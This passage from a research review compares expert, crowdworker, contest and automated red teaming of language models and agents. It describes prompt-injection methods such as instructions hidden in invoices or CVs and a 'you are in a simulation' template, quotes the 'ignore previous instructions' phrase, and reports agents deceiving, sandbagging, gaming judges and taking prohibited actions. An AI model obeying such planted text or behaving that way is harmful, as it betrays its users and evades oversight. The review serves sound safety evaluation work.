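
### What programs added to the experts' attacks

Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of what one method misses. Their defence turns any text that an agent receives from outside into an image of it. In a preliminary test with harmless instructions, six models were 2 to 300 times as likely to follow an instruction in text as a conflicting one in an image. The researchers then tested whether attackers could still divert the models from their users' tasks.

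The study used three kinds of attack. One program was trained with reinforcement learning to write a short ending for a fixed attack text. A second program used AI agents to write, test and revise complete attack texts. Seven experts typed their own attacks into a web page, where they could see the model's replies and every action it took.

The experts worked for 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000, or nearly $140 an hour. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, about 20 an hour, and 386 of them (13%) succeeded against at least one model, as text or as a picture. Each successful strategy cost about $52, but many were variants of the same idea, so each distinct idea cost more.

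The researchers then tried the attacks from all three methods on every model. The table shows how many of 42 pairs, each combining a user's banking task with an attacker's goal, had at least one successful attack.

| Model and form of the attack | Experts alone | All three methods | Added by the programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, text | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, picture | 9 | 13 | 4 |
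| Claude Haiku 4.5, text | 41 | 41 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, picture | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5, text | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, picture | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, text | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, picture | 5 | 5 | 0 |

These counts assume that the combined figures cover 42 pairs. Zhang and colleagues say they cover 45, and for that reason warn against comparing the two sets of results directly. However, the percentages they publish for these four models fit 42 pairs and cannot come from 45. For example, 83.3% is 35 out of 42, and no whole number out of 45 gives that percentage.

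Against GPT-5.4 mini, the programs succeeded on 15 pairs that seven experienced people had missed, more than a third of the total. Against GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the programs succeeded on no pairs that the people had missed. However, the people attacked those two models directly, while the researchers only replayed attacks that the programs had developed against other models. The result therefore doesn't show that only people can break the more resistant models.

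It is harder to say how much the experts added to the programs, because the programs' separate results cover a wider set of tasks. On that set, the reinforcement learning program succeeded in only 5.6% of trials against Claude Haiku 4.5 using text. The experts' combined attacks worked on 41 of 42 pairs. The first figure is an average and the second pools 386 strategies, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the experts added a lot against this model.

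The programs' results also depended on where they happened to search. For GPT-5.4 mini, the AI agents' best text attack succeeded in 21.3% of cases when the researchers turned it into a picture, while the best attack the agents developed specifically for pictures succeeded in 4.0%. An automated attacker, like a person, can therefore miss an attack it is well able to develop.

The experts and the programs also favoured different techniques. For example, the experts repeatedly planted the instruction at the end of an ordinary-looking invoice, without role-play or any claim of special authority. In one scenario, this worked on all four models when the invoice was text and on three when it was a picture. More elaborate attacks that imitated official instructions often worked on the weaker models but failed on Claude Opus 4.7.

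The programs' attacks looked more technical than people's. The AI agents wrote imitations of web traffic, demands for a particular output format, and notes about document processing. The reinforcement learning program arrived at the same short phrase against two models, and the phrase read like a reminder of unfinished work.

Someone without expertise could think of hiding an instruction in an invoice. Experience may have helped the experts recognise that a simple approach would work where elaborate ones failed, but the study had no untrained group to compare them with. The different techniques led to the same kind of failure, in which a banking assistant did something its user had not asked for.

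Human and automated attacks were not always separate. In the 2024 study, one red teamer had another language model write fake scholarly articles, then used them to persuade the target that false or harmful ideas were sound. Zhang and colleagues got the fixed attack texts for their first round of tests from an AI coding agent, which tried more than 30 candidates. Success rates reported for people may increasingly include work by AI models, and studies seldom measure how much.

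### A comparison by type of failure

In one smaller comparison, which sorted its results by type of failure, the programs did better than the people. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights. Three AI safety experts and several programs each had the same number of queries. The table compares the experts with the existing program AdvPrompter and the researchers' own program.

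| Type of failure | Experts | AdvPrompter | Researchers' program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a measure without doing the task | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Signs of hidden aims or strategic deception | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Disclosing private or restricted information | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Deliberately performing badly | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Misusing tools | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Giving misleading reasoning | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 23 | 47 |

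The researchers' program found more failures of every type, and both programs found cases of misleading reasoning, which the experts missed entirely. Giving both sides the same number of queries should have helped the experts, who could think about each one for as long as they liked. But Wei and colleagues built the winning program and designed the scoring system, and they provide little detail about how the experts worked. If the experts did not know that misleading reasoning was on the list of failures, finding none would be weak evidence that they were unable to find it.

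The program's breadth also came from people, who gave it starting examples from each of the six categories and rules that required it to cover them. When the researchers removed the coverage requirement, the program still found 44 failures, but in only two categories, while the experts' 12 failures covered five.

Some of the failures are also debatable, and an expert who saw the same answers might not have reported them. In the researchers' example of disclosed information, a model invented realistic personal details, much as Anthropic's models had made up addresses for crowdworkers in 2022. In their example of deception, a model discussed behaving differently when nobody is watching, and the researchers decline to infer any hidden intent from it.

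The study had no crowdworkers. A search found no research that tested crowdworkers, experts and automated attackers on the same target. In their 2026 list of manual exercises, Feffer and colleagues put one by Gehrmann and colleagues (2025) under both "expert red-teamer" and "domain expert", but this classification alone doesn't mean that the exercise compared the two groups.

The existing results can't be combined to compare professionals with workers. The professional red teamers of 2024 tried to get harmful answers from a small model, while the workers in the study by Guo and colleagues tried to make a newer one break rules about PINs and banned words. Either group might have done better or worse on the other's tasks.

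## What prize competitions and open platforms show

Contests produce much larger records of attacks than the paid exercises described so far, because organisers pay for the best results rather than for every attempt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest with $171,800 in prizes and 1.8 million attempts, or less than 10 cents per attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest with $40,000 in prizes and about 272,000 attempts, or about 15 cents per attempt. By comparison, Anthropic paid its crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk at least $1.50 per conversation in 2022. The prize figures exclude the cost of running the models.

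Competitors differ from crowdworkers, even though some have no more experience of attacking AI. Crowdworkers are paid for every finished set of conversations, but most competitors earn nothing. According to the security company Gray Swan (2025), which hosted the 2025 contest, 161 people won cash, or about 8% of those who took part. People who find the task dull or hopeless can leave, so most attempts come from those who enjoy it or are good at it. Organisers also usually decide in advance which failures count, because they need rules for awarding points.

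### A menu of harms at DEF CON in 2023

In August 2023, 2,244 people attacked eight chatbots over two and a half days at DEF CON. They chose from 21 challenges, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a hidden credit card number or to excuse child labour. They held 17,469 conversations, according to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. Competitors submitted 6,384 of these for grading, and judges accepted 2,702. The accepted submissions made up 15.5% of all conversations, which matches the figure in Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024).

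ITPro Today gives success rates for some of the challenges, taken from the organisers' later report. The rates cover only submitted conversations, so they leave out those that competitors considered failures.

| What the chatbot had to do | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Get a calculation wrong | 1,668 | 76% |
| Assert that an invented place exists | 1,069 | 61% |
| Reveal the card number, or grant administrator rights | 3,728 | More than half |
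| Invent or misstate a US law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat majority and minority groups inconsistently | 191 | 40% |
| Claim that some groups of people are worth less | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

Competitors succeeded most often at getting models to make factual errors, which Anthropic's crowdworkers had little reason to look for a year earlier. They succeeded least often at eliciting discrimination and excuses for abuse, which are closer to what the crowdworkers spent most of their time on. The competition's list of challenges probably explains much of this difference, because it included wrong sums and imaginary mountain ranges as failures.

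Even when given a list of challenges, people concentrated on a few. Getting a chatbot to reveal a card number attracted 12 times as many conversations as showing that it treated groups inconsistently. A competitor can see at once that a chatbot has revealed a number, but showing inconsistency takes two matched requests and a comparison of the answers.

For several challenges, the rules also required judges to accept only factual errors that they could check on Wikipedia. This let non-experts do the grading, but it excluded errors such as a wrong drug dose that only a pharmacist would notice.

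Many successful attacks required no security knowledge. One competitor asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the economy, and the chatbot described the country's large ore reserves, though Qatar is not a significant producer. An ordinary user could cause the same failure by mistake. By contrast, the well-known trick of telling a chatbot to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 attempts.

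The evidence on role-play is mixed. The organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), lists it among the successful strategies. But Axios reports that messages opening with "You are a", a common way to assign a role, worked in 9.8% of 2,413 attempts, below the average for all conversations. The rate may be lower because people used such openings more often in the harder challenges.

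Some newcomers did well. Michigan Public (2023) reported that a cybersecurity student who had never used AI before briefly led the rankings after getting a chatbot to treat the hidden card number as his name. Over the whole event, though, the three winners had 21, 19 and 18 submissions accepted, compared with an average of 1.2 per participant.

The results are averages over very different targets. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, and others supplied complete systems with extra filters. The published conversations do not identify the company, so outsiders cannot separate the results for the two kinds of target.

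### Success by type of failure in the 2025 agent challenge

Gray Swan's contest in March and April 2025 tested agents, which use tools to act on a user's behalf. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. In one, they tried to make a medical clerk's assistant reveal another patient's records. In another, they hid text in a weak CV to make a hiring assistant score it at least 8 out of 10. Competitors made more than 62,000 successful attacks, and every model failed repeatedly in every job. Pooled success was 100%, as in the 2025 contest against defences.

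The organisers sorted the jobs into four policy categories. One of these, "conflicting objectives", covers cases where the agent adopts a harmful aim that overrides its safety rules, such as overcharging for insulin to increase profits. Participants attacked directly through the chat or indirectly through planted text.

| Policy category | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
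| Confidentiality breaches | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Conflicting objectives | 7.0% | None | 7.0% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

The percentages appear to be shares of user sessions, which can contain several attempts. Per attempt, the overall success rate was only about 3.4%.

How easy each failure was to produce, relative to the others, depended on how the attack reached the model. Prohibited actions were the hardest failure to produce by chatting and the easiest to produce with planted text. A contest limited to chat would have suggested that agents rarely take prohibited actions. However, the two kinds of attack generally involved different jobs, which may explain some of the gap.

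Prizes also encourage people to satisfy the judge instead of producing the failure. One task was to make an agent write in French, which its rules forbade. A competitor had it repeat "week-end", a word that French shares with English, 100 times, and the automated judge accepted this. Another convinced the insulin seller that its product was ten times stronger than usual, so the agent did not know it was overcharging. The organisers found these cases by reading a sample and do not estimate how many of the 62,000 successes were similar.

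Competitors varied widely in skill or persistence. The top ten had 8,955 successes between them, counting each combination of model and job only once, which is at least 14% of the total. The top five tied at 924 each, which equals 21 models times 44 jobs, so they may have succeeded with every combination open to them. If so, the contest was too easy to show which of the five was the most skilled.

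### One person's template in the 2026 prompt-injection contest

Dziemian and colleagues set a harder test. Attackers had to plant text that made an agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final reply. For example, an assistant asked for urgent emails might mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

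Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used tools such as email or shopping services (4.82% of attempts), followed by agents that operated a computer through its screen (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). The order varied by model. Attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of attempts when it operated a computer and 8.9% when it used tools. The researchers built the coding scenarios from records of real work, and they suspect that these resembled the models' safety training more closely. The lower rate for coding agents may therefore partly reflect how the test was built.

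The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of attempts and 88% of successes. If the same 50 people account for both figures, they had more successes than others mainly because they made more attempts rather than because they succeeded at a higher rate. A similarly small group wrote most of the attacks in Anthropic's 2022 exercise, so this concentration can arise whether or not people are paid through prizes.

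A few individuals also had a large influence on which attacks the contest found. The researchers looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks that told the agent it was inside a simulation, and it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. One person wrote all 63, and three other people each wrote one of the next three groups. Without the person who wrote the simulation attacks, the contest might have missed the most widely effective attack in its data. Those 63 successes also share one idea, so the total of 8,648 successes greatly overstates the number of different attacks.

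Attacks that beat the most resistant model often worked on the others too. Attacks on that model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts and in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in the final results. The researchers replayed 44 of these successful attacks on the other models, and the success rate ranged from 44% to 81% depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten the least resistant models seldom worked on the most resistant ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which helped to analyse the data, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that contests are particularly useful for models that already resist known attacks.

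These rates do not predict how often agents fail in real use. Competitors saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to cause, advantages that real attackers seldom have. The organisers also asked companies to turn off their extra filters. On the other hand, each attack had only one chance to work, while a real attacker might adapt over several exchanges.

### The automation advantage on Crucible

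Crucible is an open platform run by the security company Dreadnode. In many of its challenges, players try to extract a hidden code from a language model, so a program can check whether they succeeded. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Many of the targets were old even then, such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

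About 2% of attempts succeeded, and 41% of users solved nothing. One person made 37,698 attempts, more than a sixth of the total. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* describes a similar split among more than 200 players in another contest, where about a third solved everything and many solved very little.

Mulla and colleagues compared people who attacked by hand with people who used a program to send their attacks. Their unit of analysis is the user-challenge pair, meaning one person and one challenge that person tried.

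| How the person worked | Pairs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both automation and manual work | 187 | 63.1% |
| Any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| Manual work only | About 6,300 | 47.6% |

The headline comparison, 69.5% for automated approaches against 47.6% for manual ones, counts mixed approaches as automated. Counting them as manual would widen the gap, to about 77% against 48%. Grouping them with automated attacks still obscures what automation contributed, because someone may have found the winning idea by hand and used a program only to try variations.

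People automated some challenges far more often than others, but this does not explain the gap either. Weighting the paper's manual success rate for each challenge by how often people automated that challenge gives an average of about 48%, almost the same as the overall manual rate.

The number of attempts probably explains much more. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, 8 attempts would produce at least one success 15% of the time, and 472 almost always would. Easy repetition is an advantage of automation, but it does not mean that programs wrote better attacks. People who can write such a program may also have been better attackers to begin with. Nobody assigned players to one method or the other, so the study cannot separate the effect of skill from the effect of tools.

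The labels are also uncertain, because Crucible did not record who used a program and the researchers had to infer it from the number, timing and content of messages. They first labelled sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated. Someone who gave up after five tries was therefore usually counted as manual, which lowered that group's success rate, but so was someone who succeeded on the first try.

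For less obvious cases, Mulla and colleagues used two judge models, which identified 580 and 881 sessions as automated. A session was supposed to count as automated if either judge identified it, so the total should be at least 881, but the final total is 868. The researchers acknowledge that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

The researchers work for Dreadnode, which has a commercial interest in automated red teaming, and they call the low use of automation a "substantial untapped opportunity". They publish enough detail for readers to check some of their claims. For example, they say in one place that 5.2% of users automated their attacks and in another that 5.2% of attacks were automated, but the figure matches the share of user-challenge pairs (one user's attempts at one challenge). A better test of automation would give an attack program to a random half of the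 players and allow everyone the same number of attempts.

### Fewer newcomers as contests turn to agents

Gray Swan opened its contest platform, the Arena, in September 2024, when most targets were chatbots. It relaunched the platform for agents in October 2026 with a $300,000 prompt-injection contest, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes.

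Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacking an agent can mean setting up a test environment and hiding instructions on a web page or in a forum post, which takes more technical skill. The models have also become harder to break. In the first contest, a clever attacker could usually get past even the best-defended models within about a day.

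Because of this change, a newcomer who fails against an agent may have struggled with unfamiliar tools and never tested the model's defences. The records may also come to reflect a narrower group of people, who share more of their ideas.

Fredrikson still thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. The new Arena has beginner challenges, training certificates and invitations for top performers to work on real tests, so competitors can become professional red teamers. Gray Swan needs such people, which gives it a reason to be optimistic about how quickly novices can learn. The public Arena offers only models with safeguards, but Gray Swan also runs private contests in which vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without safeguards.

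### Failures outside the list

A contest can show in detail how a known kind of failure happens, because many people repeatedly attack the same point and the organisers record every attempt. Finding failures that nobody listed in advance is a different task, and the second public event at DEF CON, in August 2024, came closest to testing it. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes how 495 people at the event looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which ran with a separate safety filter.

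The organisers gave participants documentation rather than a menu, and deliberately exaggerated its claims about the model. Each report had to give evidence that the model fell short of those claims in an important way. Participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

Most participants still tried to get harmful output past the filter, so the open brief alone did not produce broad coverage. McGregor and colleagues attribute this to the audience, since DEF CON attracts people who enjoy defeating controls.

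The organisers changed the payments during the event in response to what people submitted. On the first day, they introduced bounties of $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. They then received so many single jailbreaks that they stopped paying $50 for them that evening. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges first rejected his single prompts, benefited from the $50 bounties, and was frustrated again when single jailbreaks no longer qualified. He then gathered systematic evidence. He earned $2,350, almost a third of the total paid.

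Another participant, who had a background in policy research and in testing neural networks, won the prize for the best single submission. According to the winner's account, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they started with a jailbreak, like most people there. After talking with an organiser, they switched to attacking the claims in the model's documentation instead of its safeguards, and noticed that the documentation did not rule out legal advice.

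The winner first tried to get OLMo to agree with common legal misconceptions, but had to read every answer closely to see whether it was wrong. Asking about laws that did not exist worked better. Any summary of such a law had to be invented, so the winner did not need a lawyer to check the answers. The winner still concluded that safety tests need subject experts, who can best judge where a model's mistakes would do harm.

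The 2023 menu listed false statements about US law, and participants had 435 conversations on the subject. In 2024, one participant found the same kind of failure because they thought of a news story about a lawyer who had relied on ChatGPT. The two events used different models and rules, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests that listing a failure can lead many people to test for something few would have thought of, and that finding an unlisted failure may depend on a single participant.

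The judges' abilities also limited the findings. On the second day, the organisers required reports in English because they had struggled to grade answers in languages such as Japanese and Korean. This made failures that occur only in other languages harder to report. McGregor and colleagues also suspect they could judge every report partly because the hackers had such similar backgrounds.

The organisers discovered one unlisted flaw only when they processed the reports. They had expected the safety filter to replace a harmful answer with a fixed refusal, but it only asked OLMo to answer again with added instructions to refuse, which made jailbreaks easier. Participants did not know how the filter and OLMo worked together, so they could exploit the weakness but could not easily identify its cause.

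For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues observed three public events and interviewed 26 people. They criticise such events for letting the public evaluate only systems that companies have already built, without a say in those still in development. The prize-winning report on OLMo shows how much a participant can change once a model has been built. In response, the organisers added a warning about legal advice to the model's documentation.
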